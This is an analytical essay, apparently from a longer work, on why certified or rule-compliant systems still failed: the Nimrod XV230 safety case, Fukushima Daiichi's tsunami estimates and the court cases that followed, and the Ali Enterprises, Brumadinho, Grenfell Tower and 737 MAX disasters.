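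The review also blames pressures on the people involved. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, its chapter on the ministry's organisation, begins with a team that examined the Nimrod fleet in 1998 and warned of falling experience, too few staff and a growing conflict between resources and demands. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the next few years the ministry reorganised repeatedly and told its logistics branch, which supported aircraft in service, to cut its output costs by 20%. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a level of supervision above Baber, who told the review he had felt "abandoned". A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

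Haddon-Cave held that these pressures partly explained the failures of individuals but did not excuse them. He criticised ten people, including two former chiefs of the logistics branch. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an openly partisan web page by critics of the report, argues that the neglect began with a savings policy of January 1988 and that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of this. If the page is right, the cuts after 1998 worsened an existing problem, but the safety case was still just as poor.

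### Non-compliance that looked like compliance

The 2002 regulations required people to find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards, and a fuel fire beside a 400-degree pipe is plainly one. Coverage, one of the five premises that connect compliance with safety, therefore held.

Adequacy probably held too. The review states flatly that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. This claim is counterfactual but well supported. Test flights in the 1980s had already revealed the risk, so competent analysts had evidence to find. A remedy was also available, since the MOD stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air after the accident.

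The false premise in the Nimrod safety case was that the required work had been done properly. The project team did not follow its own safety management plan and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. In the office building, this would be like the inspector checking about half of the fire doors and writing "further work required" beside the others, and the owner signing the form without reading it.

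This makes the Nimrod a poor example of careful people failing because of a bad rule. It also means that an ordinary check would have exposed the problem in 2004, since an auditor could have counted the open hazards in BAE Systems' reports without understanding fuel systems.

That would no longer have worked after the project team rated the outstanding hazards, because the ratings removed a visible gap that had been the most useful thing in the record. An auditor who looked up H73 in 2006 would have found a hazard that somebody had identified, assessed and judged tolerable. To discover that the judgement was wrong, the auditor would have had to look inside an aircraft or ask a crew when the duct was hot. The usual reading of the accident is much more accurate about this later stage.

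### Apologies and a new regulator

BAE Systems first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Both statements appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

A day after the report was published, BAE Systems went further in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), acknowledging failings in how it had applied its own processes, accepting full responsibility and apologising unreservedly. The statement did not address the graver finding that the company had deliberately kept the number of unfinished hazards from its customer.

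Two weeks later its chairman, Dick Olver, took a question about the Nimrod at a public lecture he gave on ethical leadership. He replied that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to CAAT's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), a press release from a group that campaigns against the arms trade. The review came close to judging the ethics of a very large company, and 19 interviews may be too few for that. But the number of interviews doesn't affect the 40% and 30% figures, which describe the company's own reports.

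The ministry admitted that it had failed in its duty. In *Nimrod Review*, a short statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations. These included a new approach to safety cases, which Haddon-Cave wanted to rename "risk cases", and the naming of "duty holders" responsible for safe operation. The largest change was a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, with an independent body to audit and scrutinise air safety. The MOD (2009) called the plan the most radical reform of its airworthiness procedures since military aviation began. The authority was set up in April 2010 and issued its rules in August 2011.

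The authority's independence is limited. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the defence secretary telling Parliament that the authority would provide assurance, but the heads of the armed services would still decide whether an aircraft was safe enough to enter service.

Haddon-Cave said in the 2013 speech that the authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation. Much of the later evidence comes from the authority itself and is less favourable. In its audits, it found that people in military aviation poorly understood how to develop a robust safety case and what to use it for. It also recognised that safety cases were "all too often" a store of evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim. The authority commissioned research on the problem, which was reported in October 2016, ten years after the accident, and then revised its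 rules and guidance. A regulator has little reason to exaggerate faults in the industry it oversees, so these admissions are fairly credible.

Some of the newer guidance directly addresses what went wrong on XV230. A zonal hazard analysis examines each compartment of an aircraft for dangers created by parts being close to each other. AAPWG, a UK military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that following the recognised industry standard for such analyses may not be enough on its own to produce the evidence the military rules require. If an aircraft has been modified or has served for some time, the group expects engineers will probably need to examine the whole aircraft.

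Problems with old aircraft have continued. In November 2016 the press reported that the RAF had effectively grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious wiring faults. Reports described arcing under the floor, which could start a fire, and fire blankets that were not fireproof. This time the inspection found the danger before anyone died. Later discussion of the Sentry led Aerossurance to question how much had improved since 2006, although it also saw clear progress under new engineering leadership.

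## Why did meeting Japan's rules not protect Fukushima Daiichi?

The Nimrod's safety case failed because people had not done the work the rules required. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, did most of what the rules required about tsunamis and in some respects did more. It recalculated the height of the worst tsunami several times, and raised equipment when the industry's agreed method gave a higher figure. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the ground around four of the station's six reactors to a depth of about five metres.

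A magnitude 9.0 earthquake had already cut all six power lines to the plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and pumps have to carry that heat to the sea. Emergency diesel generators supplied the power until the waves arrived, about 45 minutes after the earthquake. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the water wrecked the seawater pumps, knocked out eleven of the twelve generators in service, and flooded the batteries of two reactors. Over the next three days, all three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted. More than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

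### A wave from Chile

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events, each with an assumed severity, that the plant has to withstand. For tsunamis, the design basis at Fukushima Daiichi was a height of 3.122 metres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) traces that number to the tide records of Onahama Port, 50 km south of the plant. The sea reached that level there in May 1960, after a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific.

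The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 metres above sea level. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it and put the main buildings of Units 1–4 at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The IAEA concludes that the main reason was the cost of lifting cooling water up a cliff for decades, though the company also wanted firm rock under the reactors. If a 3.1-metre tsunami was the worst case, this was sensible, because the pumps were almost a metre above that level and the buildings nearly seven.

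Nobody had a record of a large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench that faces the plant, so the designers assumed there was no hazard there. The trench is where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. The designers' records covered only a few hundred years, but nuclear engineers usually try to allow for events that happen about once in 10,000 years. Acton and Hibbs cite research on sediment layers suggesting that huge tsunamis struck the coast north of the plant about once in a thousand years. A 400-year record has roughly a two-in-three chance of missing an event that rare.

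According to the IAEA, engineers in other countries were already compensating for short earthquake records in the 1960s and 1970s. They took the largest earthquake known in the region, made it larger, and assumed it would happen at the point nearest the plant. They could also use evidence from similar places. Giant earthquakes had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, both on the same belt around the Pacific as Japan, so the IAEA thinks designers could have assumed a magnitude above 9 for the Japan Trench. TEPCO used the Chilean earthquake only for the height of its tsunami at a Japanese harbour, after the tsunami had crossed the Pacific.

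### Higher estimates and small changes

TEPCO's estimates rose over the following decades, and what it did about each one depended on where the estimate came from.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami at Onahama | 3.1 m | Put the pumps at 4 m |
| 2002 | The civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
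| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Judged that no change was necessary |
| 2008 | The government's earthquake forecast of 2002 | Up to 9.3 m at the pumps of Units 1–4, and 15.7 m at the south side of the site | Asked for further study |
| 2008–09 | The earthquake of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Asked for further study |
| 2009 | The civil engineers' method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |

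The Japan Society of Civil Engineers published its method in 2002, and every nuclear utility in Japan adopted it. The method prescribed which earthquake sources to simulate, based on historical tsunamis, and none of its eight zones covered the trench directly off Fukushima. It still looked cautious, because engineers had to simulate many versions of each earthquake, varying its position, depth and angle, and design for the highest wave. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, but these explored only the uncertainty about the earthquakes on the list and could not reveal one that was missing from it. The highest simulated wave came from a 1938 earthquake closer to land, which TEPCO raised from magnitude 7.9 to 8.

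At 5.7 metres, the sea would have stood 1.7 metres above the base of the pumps. TEPCO told the IAEA that it had raised the motors of the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only their motors, and received no details showing that the associated electrical equipment would survive. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), agreed that the civil engineers' method was adequate. But NISA had not asked for the calculation, did not review the result and left the tsunami height in the licence at 3.1 metres. For nine years it did not respond to the change, even though the official worst case had nearly doubled and the assumed source of the tsunami had moved from the far side of the Pacific to the sea outside the plant.

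Also in 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion forecast that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. The forecast did not include a model of the wave, so in 2008 TEPCO's engineers took a model of an 1896 earthquake, whose tsunami had reached 38 metres on the coast further north, and moved it to the part of the trench opposite the plant. This gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the south side of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

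Apart from that source, the calculation followed the civil engineers' method. With that one change, the estimate at the pumps of Units 1–4 rose from 5.7 to as much as 9.3 metres, and the calculation predicted that the sea would flood the main site. The IAEA concludes that the method could produce conservative predictions if the user chose the right earthquake.

TEPCO also simulated a repeat of the earthquake of 869, which researchers had reconstructed from the sediment its tsunami left. The simulated tsunami would not have flooded the main buildings, but it would have risen more than four metres above the original level of the pumps. The company then had five boreholes dug along the coast. The two north of the plant contained tsunami deposits, but the three to the south did not. This pattern did not fit the model well, so TEPCO proposed more surveys.

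In 2009 the utilities asked the civil engineers' society to review its list of earthquake sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami measures. TEPCO put no interim protection in place. Acton and Hibbs report that on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO told NISA about the 2008 simulations.

TEPCO's reasons had some merit. No large earthquake off Fukushima was on record, and the civil engineers' method was the agreed standard. The Cabinet Office's disaster council had decided in 2007 not to plan for an earthquake there, and the prefectures had left it out of their plans too. Japanese seismologists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench credible, and the evidence about the 869 tsunami was incomplete. But several of these reasons were not independent. The civil engineers' society and the disaster council had both left out the earthquake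 because none was on record, so their agreement added little evidence.

TEPCO could also have protected the plant while it studied the problem. At Tokai Daini, a nuclear plant further south, the Japan Atomic Power Company recalculated the plant's estimated tsunami height in 2007 to match the local prefecture's disaster plan. It got 5.7 metres and decided on a 7-metre wall around the emergency seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, above the 4.9 metres that the civil engineers' method had given in 2002.

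### What the rules did and did not demand

Japan's nuclear rules barely covered tsunamis. The government's design guide, last revised in 1990, required in general terms that natural hazards not disable a plant's safety functions. The IAEA interprets this as requiring designers to consider tsunamis, while Acton and Hibbs find only a catch-all clause about natural phenomena other than earthquakes. Under either interpretation, the guide included no method for assessing tsunamis and no pass/fail criterion for a plant's design.

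Under new guidelines issued in 2006, safety functions were not to be significantly affected by a tsunami that could be "postulated appropriately to attack but very scarcely" during the plant's life. The guidelines did not define "very scarcely" or explain how to calculate the tsunami's height. They were not legally binding, although everyone treated them as binding.

No rule required TEPCO to reassess the site's hazards, either at regular intervals or in response to new scientific findings. Japanese reports from before the accident said that the regulator had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant, a position Japan has since reversed. After the 2006 guidelines were issued, NISA wrote to all operators asking them to check their plants against them, but the letter did not specifically mention tsunamis. By the end of 2010, TEPCO had submitted reports on Units 3, 4 and 5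 without a tsunami evaluation, which it planned to complete by 2016. In February 2011, NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years after a review that focused on ageing equipment.

It is therefore hard to say whether the plant complied. It met its licence, which still assumed a 3.1-metre tsunami. TEPCO had also followed the civil engineers' method, which was voluntary. Nobody could say whether the plant met the 2006 guidelines, because nobody had decided which tsunamis it was appropriate to postulate. If the 15.7-metre tsunami counted, the plant failed them. The guidelines were a goal-setting rule, and the regulator had not yet asked for evidence that the plant met them.

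Currency failed most clearly of the five premises. By 2008 the government's forecast, the sediment from the 869 tsunami and TEPCO's own simulations all indicated a danger that the standard left out, but no rule obliged anyone to act on them. Adequacy also failed, because raising pumps to withstand water 6 metres high does not help when it reaches 13 metres. Applicability held, because the society had written its method for Japanese nuclear plants. Coverage was incomplete because, although the rules recognised tsunamis as a hazard, the method dealt only with the height of the water, not its force or the debris it carries.

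TEPCO mostly did what the rules required, which is the big difference from the Nimrod case. Acton and Hibbs suspect that TEPCO ignored the plant's detailed layout when it modelled how far water would run up the slope, but TEPCO told the IAEA that it had allowed for run-up and found the effect small. Even a perfect calculation would have omitted the earthquake that caused the disaster, because it was not among those the rules prescribed.

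The standard may have been worse than outdated. Its method was published in the same year as the forecast that contradicted it, and if the IAEA is right about practice abroad, engineers elsewhere had known for decades how to allow for a short historical record. Like the hole above the ceiling in the office building, the hazard was not covered by the rules, but the plant's owner had an engineering analysis of it by 2008.

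### A bad standard, or too much trust in standards?

Japan's parliamentary investigation called the accident a "manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Acton and Hibbs also think it was preventable and blame departures from international practice. If so, Fukushima is evidence against one poor standard and a weak regulator, and a better standard would have been the remedy.

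They argue in part that international methods would have exposed the danger, but they say only that TEPCO and NISA "might" have predicted the scale of the tsunami. Their caution is justified, because shortly before the accident the government's own seismologists had repeated a forecast of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, just north of Fukushima, with a 99% probability within thirty years. The actual earthquake released nearly 180 times as much energy as the one they had forecast.

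The 2008 simulation is also weaker evidence of foresight than it first appears. It correctly showed that the sea could flood the site, but its height was accurate partly by luck. It produced a height of 15.7 metres, close to the 15.5 metres that the water reached in 2011, but the simulated earthquake had about one-eleventh of the energy. In 2011, waves from different parts of a very long rupture happened to arrive at Fukushima Daiichi together and pile up. At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant about 12 km to the south, the tsunami was only about 9 metres high.

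Acton and Hibbs believed that this simulation assumed a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and they argued that TEPCO should have followed it up at once because that earthquake had really happened. According to the IAEA's later and fuller account, the higher figure came from a separate calculation that assumed an earthquake with no known precedent off Fukushima, and a repeat of the 869 earthquake gave about 9 metres. This helps TEPCO's case only a little, because 9 metres was enough to flood the pumps that carried heat to the sea and cooled most of the generators.

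The argument that the plant could have been better protected seems stronger, since it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the wave. A storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France in December 1999, and European countries then strengthened their plants against extreme events. Japanese operators knew about it. TEPCO could have moved generators and batteries uphill or into watertight bunkers, sealed the connections between them and the safety systems, and built a second way to remove heat. Doubts about the tsunami estimates would have given engineers more reason to take these measures.

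The IAEA largely agrees with Acton and Hibbs. It believes an independent international team would have recommended better methods, but nobody had asked for a review. However, the agency is to some extent judging others by its own guides. Its 2012 guide to flood hazards describes the Japanese method in an annex as an example of a member state's practice. An annex is not part of the standard, but the method's inclusion suggests that its reputation abroad was better then than it later became.

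The Onagawa plant, 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, shows how much depended on decisions that no rule dictated. In 1970 its owner, Tohoku Electric Power Company, estimated a design tsunami of 2 to 3 metres from historical literature, about the same as TEPCO's, but built the plant at 14.8 metres. Later estimates rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, both still below the plant. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. The one-metre margin was narrower than it sounds, given that the earthquake lowered the ground at Fukushima Daiichi by about 0.7 metres.

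Tohoku Electric deserves somewhat less credit than the comparison suggests, because it had warnings that TEPCO lacked. The coast around Onagawa is full of V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and some enormous ones had struck there before. For the same reason, the civil engineers' method gave a good answer at Onagawa and a bad one at Fukushima. But in 1970 neither plant's formal design basis reflected any of this. If Tohoku Electric had built only a little above its official figure, as TEPCO did with its pumps, Onagawa would also have been deep under water.

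On balance, the evidence supports Acton and Hibbs. A standard that allowed for earthquakes missing from the record would probably have led to a much higher design basis. But TEPCO had a better estimate by 2008 and gave its compliance with the agreed standard as one reason for not acting on it. That would have been a poor reason even under a better standard, because no standard includes what its users have learned since it was written.

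### How the courts treated a forecast that no rule had adopted

No rule had required TEPCO to use the government's 2002 forecast. After the accident, courts had to decide whether the company's executives or the state should have acted on it anyway.

In July 2022, in a suit by 48 TEPCO shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The court found the forecast "scientifically credible" and the tsunami foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on 6 June 2025, holding that the forecast had not given the managers a sufficient basis for defending the plant against so large a tsunami. Its judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, dismissed all of the shareholders' claims, which had grown to 23.4 trillion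 yen.

The High Court disapproved of the executives' conduct but found that they were not legally liable for damages. Greens Japan's *【論説】東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a political party's protest against the ruling, quotes the judges as saying that a nuclear operator has a public duty to prevent accidents using the latest knowledge, and that executives who could have ordered preventive measures should bear a heavy "social responsibility".

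The criminal courts reached a similar result. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of the same executives of negligence in 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict, as reported in The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of the two who were still alive, according to *News Watch*, a bulletin from the anti-nuclear group CNIC. In the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, 前田 (2025), an emeritus professor of law, wrote that the decision was to be expected from earlier case law on negligence.

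A court can reasonably find a forecast too uncertain to justify a conviction or damages, but an engineer needs much less certainty to act on it. The forecast put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20% in thirty years, or roughly once in 130 years. Suppose only one in ten of those earthquakes would flood Fukushima Daiichi, and the forecast had only a one in ten chance of being right. The plant would still face a flood about once in 13,000 years, close to the 10,000-year events that nuclear designers usually try to allow for. Both one-in-ten figures are only illustrative, but they show that TEPCO could think the forecast was probably wrong and still have good reason to protect the plant.

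The suits against the state instead concerned whether the forecast was reliable and whether government action could have prevented the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable for failing to make TEPCO act. Three of the four high courts below had ruled the other way, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Later judgments have been able to leave the forecast's reliability undecided. In January 2024, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court held that whether or not the forecast made the tsunami foreseeable, nobody had established that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident. The court also held that the prospect of a repeat of the 869 earthquake had not made flooding of the main site foreseeable, which agrees with TEPCO's simulation.

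TEPCO's figures partly support the point about prevention. The 2008 simulation put the sea in front of Units 1–4 at no more than 9.3 metres, lower than the ground there. Engineers building a wall to match it might have made it tall at the ends of the site and low in the middle, but the 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high when it reached the shore. This reasoning applies only if the order had been for a wall, however. Watertight rooms and generators on higher ground would have helped wherever the water came from.

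The 2024 judgment and seven others became final on 22 January 2026, according to the Japanese science ministry's *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (MEXT, 2026). On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court also cleared the state, reasoning that regulation would have been unlikely to prevent the accident. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) quotes an evacuee who complained that since 2022 courts have simply followed the Supreme Court. The Osaka judges ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen, and on 28 October the Tokyo District Court awarded 63 million yen to 212 residents, according to *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (Edaily, 2026). Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for accident damage whether or not they were at fault, so residents can win such awards without proving that TEPCO should have believed the forecast.

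## How have certified factories, dams, buildings and aircraft failed?

Before four of the five disasters, somebody had issued a document that people took as an assurance of safety. In each case, a different step in the reasoning from document to safety was wrong. Fukushima Daiichi was the exception, since nobody had certified that it could withstand the tsunami that flooded it.

| Case | Thing certified | Certifier | Criteria | What the certificate did not establish |
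|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Enterprises, Karachi, 2012 | A garment factory | RINA, an Italian company, through a subcontractor | SA8000, a labour standard | That the factory was safe on days without an audit |
| Grenfell Tower, London, 2017 | Cladding panels and insulation | The British Board of Agrément and Local Authority Building Control | Fire classifications and tests of products | How the finished wall would burn |
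| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The design of an airliner | The FAA, partly through Boeing employees | US airworthiness regulations | How pilots would react to several alarms at once |
| Brumadinho, Brazil, 2019 | A dam holding mine waste | TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary | Customary margins of stability | That the dam had such a margin |

### Ali Enterprises: certified three weeks before the fire

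On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. RINA had issued the factory's SA8000 certificate on 20 August, according to *Q & A* (2012), a statement by Social Accountability International, the New York non-profit that owns the standard. The owners' lawyer later cited the certificate as proof that they ran a model business.

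SA8000 covers working conditions in general, including the prevention of accidents and injuries. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* explains that accredited certification companies do the checking, not the standard's owner. ISO's standards work the same way. RINA subcontracted the checking to a Karachi firm called RI&CA, according to ECCHR, a legal campaign group. A European clothing buyer who trusted the certificate was therefore relying on what a subcontractor's staff had seen and reported.

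Accounts differ on what those staff saw. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says the auditor overlooked a range of safety obligations. RINA replied that conditions at the time of the fire seemed to differ substantially from those at the audit, about two months earlier. One worker's account partly supports RINA's. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

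Factory owners can easily bring in extinguishers and unlock doors for an audit, but bars on windows are harder to hide. Unless the owners fitted the bars after the audit, the auditors either missed them or saw them and passed the factory anyway. The audit report might show which, but RINA has declined to release it for legal reasons, and most of the published evidence comes from groups campaigning for the victims' families. The standard may have been partly at fault too. RINA says the accreditation body significantly revised it after the fire, especially on fire safety, which would have been less necessary if the only problem had been that the auditors were deceived.

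A Pakistani joint investigation later described the fire as a "planned terrorist activity", according to Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*. No audit of working conditions would uncover a plan for arson, but workers need a way out however a fire starts.

The certificate may also have caused harm. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) includes the argument that neither the owners nor their main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to improve a factory that already counted as safe. This is plausible, though nobody can know what KiK would have demanded without the certificate. RINA has so far faced few consequences for its role. Survivors' and labour groups filed a complaint in 2018 with the Italian contact point of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have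 compensated families and required it to improve its audits.

### Brumadinho: stable on paper

Tailings are the wet, finely ground waste left after a mine processes its ore. Mining companies store them behind dams, which they often raise in stages on top of earlier tailings. At about 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019, one such dam failed at an iron ore mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale. According to *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019), the dam collapsed suddenly and mud flowed rapidly downstream. The mud was up to 8 metres deep in places. The Construction Index's *Expert panel releases report on Brazilian dam collapse* (2019) gives the death toll as almost 300.

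The panel concluded that the tailings had liquefied. Loose, waterlogged tailings can bear a load for years because the grains rest on one another. If the grains begin to slip, the water between them takes up the load, and the material can lose most of its strength within seconds and flow. According to Water Power Magazine, the conditions the panel blamed included a steep slope and a pond that at times came close to the crest and left weak tailings there.

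Liquefaction can give very little warning. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020), the panel found that the dam had shown "no apparent signs of distress" before it failed, and Vale's monitoring systems had detected no significant movement.

In 2018 TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable, even though its engineers had calculated a safety factor below the customary threshold. The safety factor is the strength of a slope divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1 the slope is about to fail, and engineers ask for a margin above that because they never know the strength of the material exactly.

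Unlike the Karachi auditors, who may not have known about the danger, the certifier at Brumadinho had the relevant number and signed the declaration despite it. The declaration was therefore weak evidence of safety, like a pass from the lenient check in the hypothetical example.

TÜV SÜD's subsidiary depended on Vale for the work, so it had an incentive to avoid findings Vale would dislike. One disaster cannot show how much that incentive mattered, and experiments on auditors' independence are better evidence of such effects. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. The case study *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)* reports that within days of the collapse, Brazilian authorities arrested three Vale employees and two engineers whom the mine had contracted to inspect the dam.

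The expert panel did not examine any of this. NS Energy reported its chairman as saying that its mission was limited to the technical causes, and Vale has stated that its outside lawyers retained the panel. Brazil's National Mining Agency examined Vale's conduct and reported that the company had withheld information that could have prevented the disaster. The agency had therefore relied on a favourable declaration and incomplete information.

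### Grenfell Tower: the panel and the wall

On 14 June 2017 a fridge caught fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 1970s block of flats in west London. The fire reached cladding that contractors had added in a refurbishment that ended in 2016, and spread quickly up the outside of the building. BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reports that the public inquiry found toxic gases had killed all the victims or left them unconscious before the flames reached them.

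The cladding panels, sold as Reynobond 55 PE, had a core of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic, between two thin aluminium sheets. Behind them were a cavity and combustible insulation, mostly Celotex RS5000 with some Kingspan K15. The British Board of Agrément had issued certificates for Reynobond and K15, and Local Authority Building Control had issued them for RS5000 and K15. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined these certificates and found that, by the time of the refurbishment, such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool".

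The Reynobond certificate treated the panel's surface as Class 0, a British fire classification that many in the industry took as sufficient for tall buildings. Laboratories assign Class 0 after testing small samples for the heat they give off and the spread of flame across their surface. When they test a flat panel, the flame meets its aluminium face. At Grenfell, the wall could burn fiercely even if its panels met Class 0, because fabricators had cut and folded them into trays, which exposed polyethylene at the edges, and the cavity behind them gave the fire a path upwards.

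Of the five premises, applicability failed most clearly. As with the Ariane 5 software, people applied evidence about one thing to another. A more relevant test existed, in which engineers build a section of wall several storeys high, with all its layers, and light a fire at the bottom. Nobody had tested the Grenfell design this way. After the fire, the government tested a wall with the same type of panel and insulation, and it failed.

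The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers of the cladding and the insulation, which made matters worse. Arconic, which made the panels, knew from its own tests that they burned far worse when folded into trays than when riveted flat, and concealed this from its customers. Celotex put RS5000 through the large wall test, which was the right sort of test, but the pass was misleading because the company had added fire-resistant boards to the wall and left them out of its marketing. Even an honest Class 0 certificate, however, would have been poor evidence that the wall was safe. Britain has since reformed its building safety law.

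### The 737 MAX: four seconds to react

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The software used only one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

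*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes how Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS. In normal flight, Boeing classed it as "major", meaning that it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their work. Two worse classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", carry stricter requirements, so the rating affected how much protection the design needed. The rating depended on what the pilots would do.

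Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. It used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, shows how the assumptions became numbers. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second:

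0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

A pilot should be able to overcome a movement of about one degree, but a pilot who took ten seconds to react would face more than twice that.

The review team found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and occasionally minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

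Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but the test was too easy. Its engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement in service. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to pick out the problem that mattered from among all of these.

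The day before the first crash, another crew had met the fault on the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely. They cut the power to the stabiliser, as Boeing expected pilots to do, but only after several activations and with the help of an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat, who recognised what was happening and told them what to do. Boeing was right that pilots could solve the problem, but too optimistic in relying on them as the main defence against a single broken sensor.

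Boeing had some evidence of this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and no rule required it to.

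### How the regulator missed it

The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Its rule for changed products requires engineers to assess whatever they change and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the assessment because they were the same as on the previous model and were not affected by the addition of MCAS, a flight-control function. But MCAS relied on their readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and recommended extending it to unchanged parts that affect the changed ones.

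Boeing also changed the design during certification. It first intended MCAS for high speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard rating. Some certification documents never described the extension. Others covered only parts of the system, so an FAA engineer would have had to read several of them to understand the whole design.

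Few FAA engineers were available to do that. As Rushby describes, the agency relies on manufacturers' own engineers, and about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. The review team believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

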